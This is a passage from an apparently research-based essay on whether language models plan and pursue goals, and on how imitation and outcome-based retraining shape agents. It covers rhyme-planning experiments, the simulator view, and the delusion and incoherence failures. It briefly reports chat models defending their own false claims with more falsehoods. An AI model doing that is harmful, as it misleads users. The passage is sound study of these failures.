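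In small models, the line break seems to matter even less. Jacopin tested four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. He calls them all base models, although the names he gives for the two Qwen3 models belong to the tuned versions. When he replaced the whole internal state at the line break, the rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when he left the state alone. When he inserted a word there instead, the model nearly always began the line with that word and left the rhyme unchanged. Jacopin treats this as a limit on where the Anthropic result applies and doesn't claim to refute it.

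Nainani, Watts and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025). The tuned version finished the carrot couplet without planning, but it sometimes planned on short programming tasks. One task was to sort a Python list by the second item in each entry, which Python numbers 1. A feature on the word "sorted" promoted the "1" that the model would need 11 tokens later. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket too soon and the program failed its test. The base model also planned, but did worse on the tasks that required planning. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning refines planning that pretraining had already produced. However, they included only tasks that the tuned model could solve, so the base model could at best match it.

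### Could shallow regularities explain the results?

A sceptic can explain much of this without goals or plans. Many programs sort a list by its second column, so the word "sorted" might make "1" more likely by association alone. The feature that Nainani and colleagues identified is in the network's first layer, where the model has barely begun to process the task. Ma and Rui similarly note that the line break may collect information about the rhyme word only because attention copies information from earlier tokens, even if nothing later uses it. The Professor Smith prompt also has a shallow explanation, because careful-sounding text is more often true.

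The experiments that change a model's internal state answer part of this objection. Changing the rhyme information at the end of the first line alters the second line, so the model uses that information. Hanna and Ameisen also tested whether the "accountant" features directly make "an" more likely. The effect became much weaker when they held the model's other features fixed, so at least part of it passes through an intermediate step. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote towards words that the researchers had chosen for it, which an association with carrots can't explain. But a feature that causes a later word might still be the start of a memorised association, so these experiments don't show how much computation follows it.

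The larger problem for premise 3 is that the models studied don't seem to have a single planning mechanism that works for any goal. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan piecemeal, with separate mechanisms for separate tasks. Maar and colleagues found that Gemma2 9B uses different components to carry a planned rhyme and a planned answer to a question. However, these models are far smaller than the ones that now run as agents, and both studies found more planning in larger models. The studies also looked only at plans for single words or rhymes, and a model might have separate mechanisms for placing words while still having a more general one for a character's aims.

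Hanna and Ameisen suggest a reason why pretraining might teach little planning. The training text always continues with the writer's words, not the model's. If a model doesn't plan for "accountant" and so fails to predict the "an" before it, the text supplies the "an" anyway, and the model never has to finish a sentence that it began badly. In reinforcement learning, a model continues from its own earlier choices, which may put more pressure on it to plan. If this is right, outcome-based training may have to teach some of the planning that, under premise 4, it would reuse.

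### Goals held over longer texts

The second lines in Ma and Rui's couplets run to about eight tokens before the rhyme, while the Codex run described earlier used 13 million. Other researchers have tried to decode content further ahead, such as the topic of a paragraph that the model is about to begin or details of a story that it hasn't yet written. Hanna and Ameisen tested the claim about stories by taking prompts that led a model to introduce different animals and copying the internal state from the end of one prompt to the end of another. The source prompt's animal appeared in the other prompt's story less than 10% of the time. The text before the animal also gave little sign of preparation. In one story, a "small, curious" fox runs into a garage, and many other animals could have taken its place.

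Results on ordinary prose are also negative. When Ma and Rui tried to predict the word that a model would write eight tokens later, their classifiers did no better than guessing from word frequencies. But this test would miss most goals. David's ambition makes him more likely to apply for the post, but it hardly affects which word comes eighth in the next sentence.

Maar and colleagues point to evidence that covers a longer stretch of text. When a prompt nudges a model towards a wrong answer, the model often writes a chain of reasoning that justifies that answer, which suggests that the answer influenced the text well before it appeared. But the nudge remains in the prompt, so it could be influencing each step directly, without the model carrying a plan forward.

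An agent can also reread its goal when it needs it. Most of the models that Ma and Rui studied went back to the rhyme word when they needed it, and Codex could reread its milestones in a file. Once a story has revealed David's ambition, the model can look back at that part of the text. The fact that internal plans don't reach far ahead is therefore a weaker objection to the argument than it first appears. Premise 3 still requires that a model can work out a useful next step when it rereads an unfamiliar goal. Experiments on rhymes, articles and sorting commands can't show that, because the training data contain so many examples of each.

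## Predicting an agent and being one

Suppose a model could work out a useful next step towards an unfamiliar goal each time it reread that goal, an ability the experiments on rhymes can't show. Someone who holds the opposing view could still say that the model was only predicting what an agent would do. There are four proposed differences between predicting an agent and being one. Pretraining scores a model on matching text, while an agent succeeds by changing the world. An agent also takes steps that have value only because of later results, keeps the same goal from one context to another, and learns from what happens after it acts.

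How much these differences matter depends on whether "the model" means the trained network or the character whose words the network produces.

### The network and its characters

*Simulators* (Janus, 2022) calls the network a simulator and the people and things in its text simulacra. The essay compares the network to the laws of physics, which govern a student taking an exam, though a wrong answer is the student's mistake. Similarly, the network is a rule for getting from the text so far to the next token, and any beliefs and aims in the text belong to the characters. The same network can continue a smuggler's plan or a customs officer's, or write both into one story.

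Janus's "prediction orthogonality thesis" holds that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goals and any level of skill, within the limits of its own capability. A model can therefore get better at prediction without simulating more effective agents. For example, a network that gets better at predicting weak chess players will imitate their losing play more accurately.

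The characters can still plan and act, as they can on the "operating system" view that Marks and colleagues describe. Janus adds that a network can do something useful or dangerous only by simulating something. The distinction between predicting an agent and being one doesn't settle how capable the character is.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe the same situation as role play. A chat program built on a base model plays the part described in its prompt, but there is no actor behind the part with an agenda of his own. They compare the program to an improviser because it hasn't settled on one character in advance. They illustrate this with a game of 20 questions in which the program says it has thought of an object but hasn't picked one. It gives answers that fit its earlier answers, and if the player asks for the object and then regenerates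 the reply, the program will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well.

A goal that exists only in this way is a weak basis for a long project. If a story hasn't yet explained why David gave Linda a lukewarm reference, a base model could write one continuation in which he is scheming and another in which he honestly doubts her abilities. Shanahan and colleagues mention an easy remedy for the game: have the program record its object in a hidden monologue. The files that held Codex's specification recorded its goal in much the same way.

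### Matching text and changing the world

Prediction and outcome-based training each adjust the network to raise an average. Let D be the distribution of the training text, p the model's own distribution, and R the reward for a finished attempt:

- Prediction: maximise E[log p(x)], with x drawn from D.
- Outcome-based training: maximise E[R(x)], with x drawn from p and the environment's replies.

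When a model is trained to predict text, the texts are fixed and it can change only how well it scores on them, whereas in outcome-based training its choices also affect which attempts are averaged into its score.

Suppose that many forum threads describe the same website fault. In 70% of them the owner restarts the server, which does nothing, and in 30% the owner reads the error log, which reveals the cause. The best predictor gives the two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and its average loss is 0.61. A model that chose the log 99% of the time would repair far more websites, but its loss would be 3.23, so pretraining would push it back towards restarting the server. However, the predictor already gives the action that works a probability of 0.3. Reward, or a prompt that made the owner sound experienced, could make that action more common without teaching the model anything new.

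Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, doesn't think that learning to predict text prepares a model to learn from outcomes. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), an interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, he said that prior knowledge has to be an initial belief about some truth. He argued that text prediction has no goal, so there is no right thing to say and no ground truth for a prior to be about. He doesn't count next-token prediction as a goal because the predictor doesn't influence the tokens that arrive. He also questioned whether language models have a model of the world, since they predict what a person would say and not what will happen.

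Patel expanded his reply in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*. Developers have used reinforcement learning to produce models that win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad and write entire working applications, both of which test the models against a ground truth. Patel argues that reinforcement learning from scratch could not have produced these results, because a model needs a reasonable starting point from human data. He cares less about whether people call that starting point a world model or a model of humans than about whether it helps the model learn from the tests. He also compares two programs that played Go. AlphaZero, which did not start from human games, was better than AlphaGo, which did, but the human data did not keep AlphaGo from becoming superhuman.

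Patel cites no experiment that tried to reach these results from random weights, but his claim is plausible, because a network that emits random tokens will almost never write a program that runs and so will have very few successes to learn from. AlphaZero didn't face this problem, because a game of Go produces a winner even when both players are beginners.

Sutton's argument about priors also seems to require the ground truth too early. A traveller can form expectations of a city from novels, which nobody wrote as forecasts, and check them on arrival. Those expectations are about something real, even though no one corrected them while the traveller was reading. In the interview with Patel, Sutton accepted that a mathematics problem can give a model the goal of finding a proof, but he objected that mathematics is more like computation, whereas an agent has to learn how the empirical world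 responds to its actions. Software is in between, since fixed rules determine how code runs but an unfamiliar system can still surprise the person repairing it.

Sutton's other worry is historical. He said researchers could always start from human knowledge and add methods that scale later, but in practice they became locked into the human knowledge and lost to people who relied on experience and computation. Patel largely agrees with this as a forecast of which approach will eventually win, and expects that a method that starts from nothing will probably outperform today's models one day. Premise 4 concerns only the models that developers train now, which start from human text.

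Patel also describes imitation as reinforcement learning with an episode of one token. Imitation can be formulated that way, but in pretraining the model's prediction never affects what it has to predict next.

### Steps taken for later results

Sutton used chess to explain how an agent learns to value intermediate steps. The agent has a value function, which predicts the final result from the current position. If the agent takes an opponent's piece, the predicted chance of winning rises, and that rise immediately reinforces the move. Sutton applied the same idea to a founder who may wait ten years for a company to pay off. Signs of progress make success look more likely, which rewards the steps along the way.

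Janus points out that the network generates no text during pretraining, so nobody evaluates the consequences of its output. Pretraining gives the network no incentive to steer documents towards dull, repetitive sentences, which are easy to predict, though a system that valued accurate prediction as a goal might try to do so.

However, the people who produced the training data did choose steps for the results they would bring later. When a grandmaster gives up a pawn for an attack ten moves later, a network that predicts the sacrifice outputs a step with a long-term purpose, even though its training gave it no credit for the attack. It may have copied the sacrifice from similar games, or it may have worked out from the position that the attack would succeed. We can't tell which from the scoring rule, and only the second would help it in an unfamiliar position.

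### One goal across contexts

Base models clearly fail the test of pursuing the same goal in every context, because the characters they write change with the scene, and characters with opposing goals can appear on the same page. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Janus quotes, compared GPT-3 to a chameleon that can take the shape of many agents, or an engine that can drive them.

Doing a long task well requires less than this, since the goal only has to last as long as the job, as Codex's did. A base model may not keep a goal even that long, because the text it generates can change scene or follow the familiar plot in which an ambitious villain makes one careless mistake and falls. Writing the goal in a file protects against forgetting it, but protects less against a plot in which the hero fails.

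### Learning from what follows

Sutton said that language models are never surprised by what happens, meaning that an unexpected reply doesn't change them. Patel answered that they do adapt within a context, for example when a model notices that its approach to a mathematics problem is wrong and starts again. These adaptations are usually short-lived. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes continual learning as the ability to keep improving throughout a system's existence, and notes that a typical language model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next.

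Steven Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* that training a model to imitate a learner doesn't give it the ability to keep learning. He imagines a program that learns the video game Breakout over a million rounds by adjusting its own weights. A second network learns to predict the program's moves, and its weights are then frozen. To keep improving as the program did, the frozen network would have to use its temporary internal activity to reproduce the effects of millions of weight changes, which Byrnes thinks is impossible in practice. By the same reasoning, a language model can imitate a person as he is today, or as he would be after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics, but it can't imitate how he learns well enough to reproduce years of work building a new field.

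A commenter objected that a model can write notes and read them later, so it doesn't have to do all its learning in one pass through the network. Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which developers train a model on text without any linear algebra and then give it a linear algebra textbook. A network that has never learned what a matrix is would have to make sense of the book again for each new token, and its own notes would be just as obscure to it. He predicted that the model would fail on hard problems that the book doesn't answer, but said nobody had tried the experiment. The commenter thought reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations it could use.

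This disagreement is mainly about projects that require many new concepts that build on one another. A C compiler isn't such a project, because people have written about compilers for decades. Byrnes himself says that someone who had read two billion lines of code could complete eight-hour software tasks without learning anything new. If he is right, the lack of continual learning limits how original or how long a project can be, but a great deal of long-horizon work falls within those limits.

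### What training rewarded and what it built

*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Alexander, 2026) argues that the rule used to score a network in training doesn't show how the network works inside. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but a person doing arithmetic isn't thinking about either, and a monk uses the same kind of brain to keep a vow of celibacy. According to one theory in neuroscience, brains also learn largely by predicting the next sensation, yet people can still reason. Alexander cites research by Anthropic on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Although training rewarded only the right token, the network learned to keep count of its position in the line, using spiral-shaped curves in a six-dimensional space, which it rotates to make comparisons.

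The example shows that training a network on prediction doesn't rule out planning, but it doesn't show that any particular network plans. The comparison with evolution also overstates the case that language models plan. Animals that chose badly tended to leave fewer descendants, so evolution selected for the consequences of behaviour over a whole life, which pretraining doesn't do. Alexander acknowledges that the comparison is slightly off, because the counterpart of evolution is the company that designs the model.

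The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy takes a position between Sutton's and Patel's. In remarks that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, Karpathy says that training by imitation produces "ghosts or spirits" rather than animals. He considers them a different kind of intelligence and thinks developers can and should make them somewhat more animal-like over time.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has listed five routes by which a language model could produce goal-directed behaviour:

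- It imitates an agent.
- Someone asks it which actions would have led to a given result.
- It develops goal-directed reasoning internally because this improves its predictions.
- Developers fine-tune it with reinforcement learning.
- A surrounding program has it predict the consequences of many actions and then selects among them.

Christiano thought that imitation was probably the most common of these when he wrote, and that the internal route was much more speculative. Imitation, asking about results, and the surrounding program all work without changing the network. He allowed that reward in fine-tuning might select and strengthen one of the other behaviours or create goal-directed behaviour from scratch, and premise 4 depends on the first possibility.

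### Three hard cases

A historian who has studied a general's campaigns correctly predicts that he will feint towards a northern bridge and cross the river further south at night. She knows how he pursues a goal but isn't pursuing one herself. She commands no troops, and she would get as much credit for correctly forecasting a disaster. Then the general falls ill, and his staff start sending her reports from the front and issuing her forecasts as orders. Her forecasts now direct the army towards his goal, even if she doesn't care who wins. She needed no new skill for this, only a messenger in each direction. If the enemy does something the general never faced, she can continue only if she has been reasoning from his aims, his supplies and the terrain rather than relying on his habits. Even then, she will repeat mistakes that he would have made.

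In the second case, a network trained to predict grandmasters' chess moves is used to play a game. A program gives the network the moves so far, plays the move to which the network assigns the highest probability, adds the opponent's reply and repeats. Here too, only the use of the network is new, and its moves serve the goal of winning even though it was never rewarded for a win. But even rare mistakes add up over a long game, and after one the network may have to play from positions that grandmasters rarely reach.

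A player with a value function could compare its options before moving. That sounds like new machinery, but a value function is itself a prediction of the result, and records of chess games usually include the result. If the training records give it at the end, a program can try each legal move for White, add it to the record and ask the network for

p(White wins | moves so far, candidate move).

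The program then plays the move with the highest value. This is the last of Christiano's routes, and it needs a short loop of code but no further training. The estimates would reflect how games between grandmasters turn out, so they would be unreliable for moves that grandmasters never play. Treating a move as evidence about the result also causes other problems. Software work has no list of legal moves, so the network would have to suggest the candidates itself.

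In the third case, developers connect a base model to a command line and start its text with the log of a determined engineer who is trying to repair a program. Software runs each command the model writes and adds the real output to the log. The software has to interrupt the model after every command because such logs also contain the computer's replies, which the model would otherwise make up. The test results now come from the computer rather than the author of the story, which removes the contrast at the core of the opposing view. Shanahan and colleagues write that when a similar system has access to email or a bank account, the difference between acting for oneself and role-playing it starts to look "a little moot". Money that someone has sent to a real account is gone even if the program was only playing a part.

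The model can keep working without a salary or reputation to motivate it, provided it continues the log as people do when they persist after a failed test. It may still lack the skill to find the right repair. Using the model in a new way can't supply knowledge it lacks, but further training might, either by building new mechanisms or by improving existing ones. Sutton endorses John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, and by that standard the measure of this system is how often it repairs the program.

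### What the distinction defeats

Knowledge, one of the three senses of goal pursuit, was never in dispute. Sutton accepts that language models can predict what a person would say, and the historian had this kind of knowledge before anyone followed her orders.

The distinction between predicting an agent and being one most weakens the claim that a base model has a lasting goal of its own. A scheming David in a base model's output is not evidence that the network is ambitious, because a different prompt would produce a loyal David and pretraining gave the network no stake in either. This conclusion may not extend to models after reinforcement learning. Shanahan and colleagues limit their account to base models and warn that fine-tuning may start to break down the distinction between the simulator and the characters it simulates.

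Predicting an agent can still produce competent work. A repaired program works whether the system that repaired it was pursuing a goal or predicting someone who was. But a pretrained network reproduces common mistakes along with good moves, and its weights stay fixed while it works. At step 1, a good prediction of what a competent agent would do can be a competent action if something carries it out. By step 200, the network is continuing a record of 199 steps that no person took. If some of those steps were mistakes, the most likely continuation may be more mistakes.

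## Why imitating successful agents does not by itself give a good agent

An agent that takes whatever action a text predictor expects of a capable agent could go wrong by step 200 of a task, even if the predictions matched human records perfectly. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) and *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski et al., 2024) use probability theory to describe two ways this can happen. People in the records may have acted on information that the records leave out, and the model continues as if it had that information. The people may also have been bad at finishing what they started, in which case the model avoids plans that it could have finished. A larger model or more data of the same kind would not help, because the predictions already match the data.

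### Acting on information the model never had

Douglas and colleagues imagine a trader who can tell whether a stock is about to rise or fall, perhaps from private data. Rises and falls are equally likely. She buys before a rise, sells before a fall and always makes a profit. A model learns from records that show her trades and results, but not what she knew. It correctly predicts that she buys half the time and that a profit follows every trade:

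P(profit | buy) = P(profit | rise, buy) × P(rise | buy) + P(profit | fall, buy) × P(fall | buy) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1.

Then the model starts trading. It also buys half the time, but its choices have no connection with the market, so the chance of a rise stays at 1/2 when it buys:

P(profit | do(buy)) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2.

In the theory of causation, do(buy) means that something other than the trader's usual reasons caused the purchase. The model loses money on half its trades but predicts a profit after every one. Goal-conditioning, which means asking a predictor which action is likely given that the goal was reached, doesn't help. The trader made a profit on every day in the records, so conditioning on profit leaves the predicted actions unchanged.

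A better expert makes the error larger. If the trader were right 60% of the time, the model would predict a profit 60% of the time and make one 50% of the time, a gap of 10 percentage points. If the trader were always right, the gap would be 50 points.

Douglas and colleagues call this error an auto-suggestive delusion. Their example is a language model that is asked who wrote a research paper and, lacking the information, guesses "Maxwell". In human writing, a name usually appears because the writer knew it, so once the guess is in the text, the model continues as if Maxwell were the author. Something similar could happen in a long software task. An engineer writes "the leak is in the cache" in her log after looking at a memory graph that she doesn't include. A model that produces the same sentence without having seen a graph might then spend hours rewriting the cache.

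One might expect bad results to correct such an error quickly. Ortega and colleagues show that they may not, using a game with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows which is best chooses it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A model imitates the expert without knowing which machine is best, so its first choice is random. Suppose it picks machine 3. If the expert had made that choice, the probability that machine 3 is best would rise from 0.2 to 0.6, and the model updates as if the expert had. The machine then pays nothing, and Bayes' rule gives

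(0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.75) = 0.15 / 0.45 = 0.33.

The failed attempt has left machine 3 looking better than it did at the start. An agent that learned only from the result, and drew no conclusion from its own choice, would calculate

(0.2 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.75) = 0.05 / 0.65 = 0.08.

Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each rule. In one run, the imitating model chose the same wrong machine 19 times and won five times. In another it also settled on a wrong machine, and in the third it found the best one. With the corrected rule, the agent mostly chose the best machine by the end of all three runs.

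The delusion disappears if the model can see everything the expert relied on, and it shrinks if the model can see most of it. In software work, an agent can open many of the files an engineer would have consulted, but it can't recover a remark a colleague made in the corridor. Reasons written into the record help in the same way. Ortega and colleagues conclude that imitation "requires knowing the reasons behind actions", which most human records leave out.

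Ortega and colleagues state that, in general, expert demonstrations alone are not enough to train an agent to imitate the expert. Their remedy is to have an expert watch the model act and say, at each point, what she would have done. She must be able to see the hidden information and respond to situations the model has created. An archive of finished documents can't provide this feedback.

### Avoiding plans that need several good moves

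The other failure can occur even when nothing about the task is hidden. Douglas and colleagues illustrate it with a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. A player who chooses three diamonds scores 1. A player who starts with a heart scores 1 with probability 1/2, whatever they choose later. Any other sequence scores 0. The best strategy is therefore to choose three diamonds.

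Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random. Those who start with a diamond win a quarter of the time, because they also have to choose a diamond in both of the remaining rounds. Those who start with a heart win half the time. Goal-conditioning on a win gives

P(diamond first | win) = (1/2 × 1/4) / (1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2) = (1/8) / (3/8) = 1/3.

This prediction is correct, since two thirds of the winners started with a heart, but it is a poor guide to how the agent should play, because the agent would finish the plan better than the players did. Every winner who started with a diamond played two more, so the agent would do the same and win every game it started with a diamond. But it starts with a diamond in only a third of its games and wins only half of the rest, so its overall win rate is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

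Douglas and colleagues call this problem predictor-policy incoherence. In *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, Karwowski and Douglas (2025) describe it as answering the wrong question. An agent should judge whether an action leads to the goal given its own later choices, but goal-conditioning evaluates the action as if the agents in the data would make those choices.

The difference between the two questions grows with the length of the plan. Suppose the game lasts ten rounds and the best strategy is ten diamonds. Random players who start with a diamond complete the plan once in 512 attempts, and the conditioned agent starts with a diamond with probability 1/257, or about 0.4%. The problem remains if the players are fairly careful. If they choose the first card at random but then get each of the next nine right with probability 0.9, those who start with a diamond complete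 the plan 39% of the time, and the agent starts with a diamond 44% of the time. It still chooses the coin toss more often, even though it would always complete the ten-diamond plan if it started with a diamond.

The example depends on the coin toss. Karwowski and Douglas prove that when actions have fixed effects, conditioning at each step produces the same distribution of attempts as sampling whole attempts from the successful ones in the data. If the reward also involves no luck, every such attempt succeeds, however careless the original players were. Incoherence therefore does harm when the agent has a safer option that sometimes works or earns partial credit. Long projects usually include one, such as patching a symptom instead of redesigning the part that causes it.

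Prompting for an expert player could also reduce incoherence, if the data include experts and label them as experts. But experts often act on better information than other people do, so imitating them can make the delusion worse.

### Retraining on the agent's own attempts

Douglas and colleagues show that both failures have the same remedy, which is to retrain the model on what happens when it acts. For incoherence, they define an operator G that turns one policy into another:

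G(π)(a | s) = P_π(a | s, win).

In words, the new policy takes each action as often as the old policy took it in that situation in the games it won. One can picture this as letting the agent play many games, keeping the wins and training on them. In the three-card game, the probability of starting with a diamond changes as follows:

| Rounds of retraining | Probability of a diamond first | Expected reward |
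|---|---|---|
| 0 (random players) | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 9/10 |

Round 1 is the goal-conditioned agent described earlier. Its first move is more cautious than the random players', but it wins more often because it plays the later cards perfectly. From then on, a first diamond always wins and a first heart wins half the time, so each round doubles the odds that the agent plays a diamond first. After k rounds the probability of a first diamond is 2ᵏ / (2ᵏ + 4), which is above 99% after ten rounds.

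The agent needs fewer rounds when the original data is better. In the ten-card game, an agent that learned from random players needs nine rounds to reach an even chance of starting with a diamond. An agent that learned from the careful players passes that point in the second round.

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to an optimal policy under certain conditions. The task must have a finite number of steps, situations and actions, and give a single reward, win or lose, at the end. The starting policy must also have full support, meaning that it gives every action in every situation a probability above zero. If nobody in the data ever started with a diamond, the agent would never win that way, and retraining could not make it more likely.

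The proof works backwards from the end of the task. At the last step, each round of retraining multiplies the probability of each action by its chance of winning, then rescales. After k rounds, the probability of action a is proportional to π₀(a) × P(win | a)ᵏ, where π₀ is the starting policy, so the probability of any action with a lower chance of winning than the best one approaches zero. Once the last step has settled, the same reasoning applies to the step before it, and so on back to the first.

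In their later paper, Karwowski and Douglas prove that expected reward never falls from one round of retraining to the next. They also show that when actions have fixed effects, many rounds of retraining give the same policy as conditioning the original model once on a much stricter standard, so the original model could already produce the better policy without retraining. In the card game, four rounds are equivalent to asking which cards a player probably chose, given that the same cards would have won four times in a row.

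These guarantees assume exact probabilities, which a neural network only approximates. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, had already proved convergence for a related method in a more general setting, also without approximation. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, found that labeling each attempt with the outcome it happened to reach and then imitating the attempt doesn't necessarily improve the policy, although a simple change to the method guarantees improvement under some assumptions.

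Retraining corrects the delusion by breaking the link between actions and hidden information. The model's own trades are unrelated to the market, so half of its purchases lose money, and a model trained on these records learns to predict a profit only half the time. This works only if the records include the losses. If developers kept only the profitable trades, every trade in the new data would end in a profit, as in the expert's records, and the model would learn the same false prediction again. Training on agent records that include only successes could have this effect.

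Retraining gives the model a correct estimate of its chances, but not the trader's private data, so it still loses half its trades.

### The padlock and tic-tac-toe

Douglas and colleagues tested the remedy on two small games. In the first, the player opens a padlock by flipping its 15 switches, one at a time, until they all match a secret code. Only the last five digits of the code change between games. The experts in the training data know the whole code, so they never need more than 15 moves.

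A small transformer, the type of network used in language models, learned from the experts' games for 2,000 training steps. It could learn the first ten digits but had no way to know the other five. Experts don't retry switches, so after the model had flipped some of the last five, it predicted that the lock would open. It then trained for another 2,000 steps on games it had played itself, with the failures marked as failures.

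The delusion, measured as the divergence between the model's predictions that the lock would open and the true probabilities, fell from 1.386 to 0.177. A model that was certain the lock would open would score 1.386 if the true chance were 25%, and 0.177 if it were 84%. The share of games in which the model opened the lock hardly changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%. A third model, trained for 4,000 steps on random moves without any expert games, opened the lock in 0.05% of games.

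Retraining mostly corrected the model's false confidence and preserved the ten digits it had learned from the experts, but it did not make the model much better at searching for the other five. The third model is also a weak comparison, because it learned only from random moves and was never trained to improve on its own attempts.

For the second game, the researchers trained a model with 2.7 million parameters on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe. They conditioned it on winning and had it play against an opponent that moved at random. They then retrained it on 10,000 of its own games and repeated the process. A win scored 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. When the model went first, its average score rose from 0.71 to 0.82 after one round and 0.83 after two. When it went second, its score rose from 0.62 to 0.68, even though it had always gone first in the retraining games. Both scores are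 low, since a perfect player who goes first beats a random opponent almost every time.

Incoherence did not fall steadily in this experiment. When the conditioned model went first, its incoherence fell from 4.48 to 4.05, then rose to 4.63. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since under the theorem incoherence has to disappear only in the limit, but it is unclear whether the model played better because it had become more coherent. Karwowski and Douglas provide some evidence that coherence and performance improve together. Over four rounds of exact retraining on 140 small random tasks, they found that expected reward within each task rose almost exactly as incoherence fell, with an average correlation of 0.98.

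### What this gives each side of the argument

Opponents can point out that a perfect predictor may be a poor agent, and that reading more wouldn't make it a better one. Human writing can't show how often this model completes a plan, or what happens when it acts without the knowledge a human writer had. The model can learn these things only from its own attempts or from someone who watches them. This counts against the strong version of the conclusion, that later training can add almost nothing.

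A supporter of the argument can reply that the remedy keeps what the model learned from others, which is the kind of reuse that premise 4 describes. In the card game, retraining only changed how often the agent chose moves already in the data. It needed no expert, and better examples at the start saved several rounds. The padlock model did far better than the one that had seen no experts.

However, the padlock result provides little evidence about premise 3. The model kept ten digits of a code, which are facts about one lock and not a method for pursuing new goals. Only the search for the last five digits needed a method, and the model learned little about that from either the experts or the retraining.

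Douglas and colleagues also suggest that these failures might be useful for safety, since developers could deliberately choose training data that leave a model mistaken about which long plans it could carry out. But they expect both failures to fade with further training on the model's own outputs, so this safeguard would be easy to lose.

### Related failures in language models

The two failures still don't seem to have been tested directly in language models. Douglas and colleagues presented their work as a workshop poster at the machine-learning conference ICLR, and named full-scale language models as a clear next step. Karwowski and Douglas used only small tasks that they could solve exactly, and also left experiments with trained sequence models to future work. Other researchers have found behaviour in language models that resembles the two failures, but it could have other causes.

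*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) gives the closest parallel to the Maxwell example. It tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on questions that they often answered wrongly and then defended with further false claims. When asked about those claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%. The models could reject most of the false claims, but had continued from their first answer instead. Both had already gone through chat training, which evidently had not removed the problem.

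*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) reports that the tendency of one unsupported claim to follow another grows with model size in Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. An unsupported claim was 1.28 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one in the smallest model, and 2.85 times as likely in the largest. Part of the effect comes from topics the model knows nothing about. In answers with both kinds of claim, the ratios were 1.08 and 1.71.

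A model's mistakes can also act as evidence about the kind of agent that is making them. Suppose 90% of the bookkeepers in a body of text make errors in 1% of their entries, and the other 10%, who are careless, make errors in 30%. Before seeing any entries, a predictor gives the next one a 3.9% chance of being wrong. After seeing one error, it gives a 77% probability that the bookkeeper is careless and a 23% chance that the next entry is also wrong. This reasoning is sound when the predictor is reading someone else's accounts, but if a model generates the accounts itself, the same reasoning makes it more likely to err again after each error.

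*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) reports behaviour of this kind. The researchers gave models a dictionary that assigns a number to each word, and asked them to look up one word per turn and keep a running total. The models didn't have to plan anything, and all but the smallest were almost always right on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested, with 32 billion parameters, had made a mistake in more than half its runs. The researchers then rewrote the history to include more or fewer wrong totals. The more errors they inserted, the worse the models did at turn 100. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at that turn when the history was correct, but they also got worse as the errors increased.

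Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that training on results makes a model aim at the right answer instead of a likely continuation. The other is that the software removes a model's earlier reasoning from the history, and the models worked out each new turn without referring to their previous answers. Removing the history also reduced the effect in models that did not reason first, so reinforcement learning may not be the reason. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) adds that the difficulty of each step matters. Models that only had to add one to a written counter kept the count on runs where the harder task of keeping a running total fails.

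Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested Gemma2 models on a task much like Ortega's slot machines. They showed the models a history in which someone had repeatedly pressed one of ten buttons. The 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, even when its rewards were low, a habit the researchers attribute to training on text. The 27-billion-parameter model chose it only 14% of the time, but it settled too early on the best button it had tried and left others untested. The models reasoned correctly about how to choose 87% of the time, but in 64% of those cases they still pressed the button with the best rewards so far instead of following their reasoning. Reinforcement learning on their own attempts made them explore more and act on their reasoning more often, though their exploration remained poor.

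Training on a model's own outputs may also make it a worse predictor. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) found that models trained with human feedback become worse at predicting arbitrary text. They suggest that these models restrict themselves to phrases that recur in their replies to the same prompt and serve as a blueprint for the whole answer. A blueprint makes a model's later words easier to predict, so it might help with the problem of the card-game agent, which failed because it did not take its own later moves into account. This connection is a guess, because Li and colleagues studied the structure of replies, not success at a task.

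## Why outcome-based training would reuse what pretraining left

In the card game of Douglas and colleagues, retraining could teach the model to start with a diamond only because the original players sometimes did so. Outcome-based training likewise can strengthen only what a model sometimes does, so its results depend heavily on how the model behaves before it earns its first reward. According to premise 4, pretraining has already given the model a usable way of pursuing goals, and adapting it is easier than building another through training.

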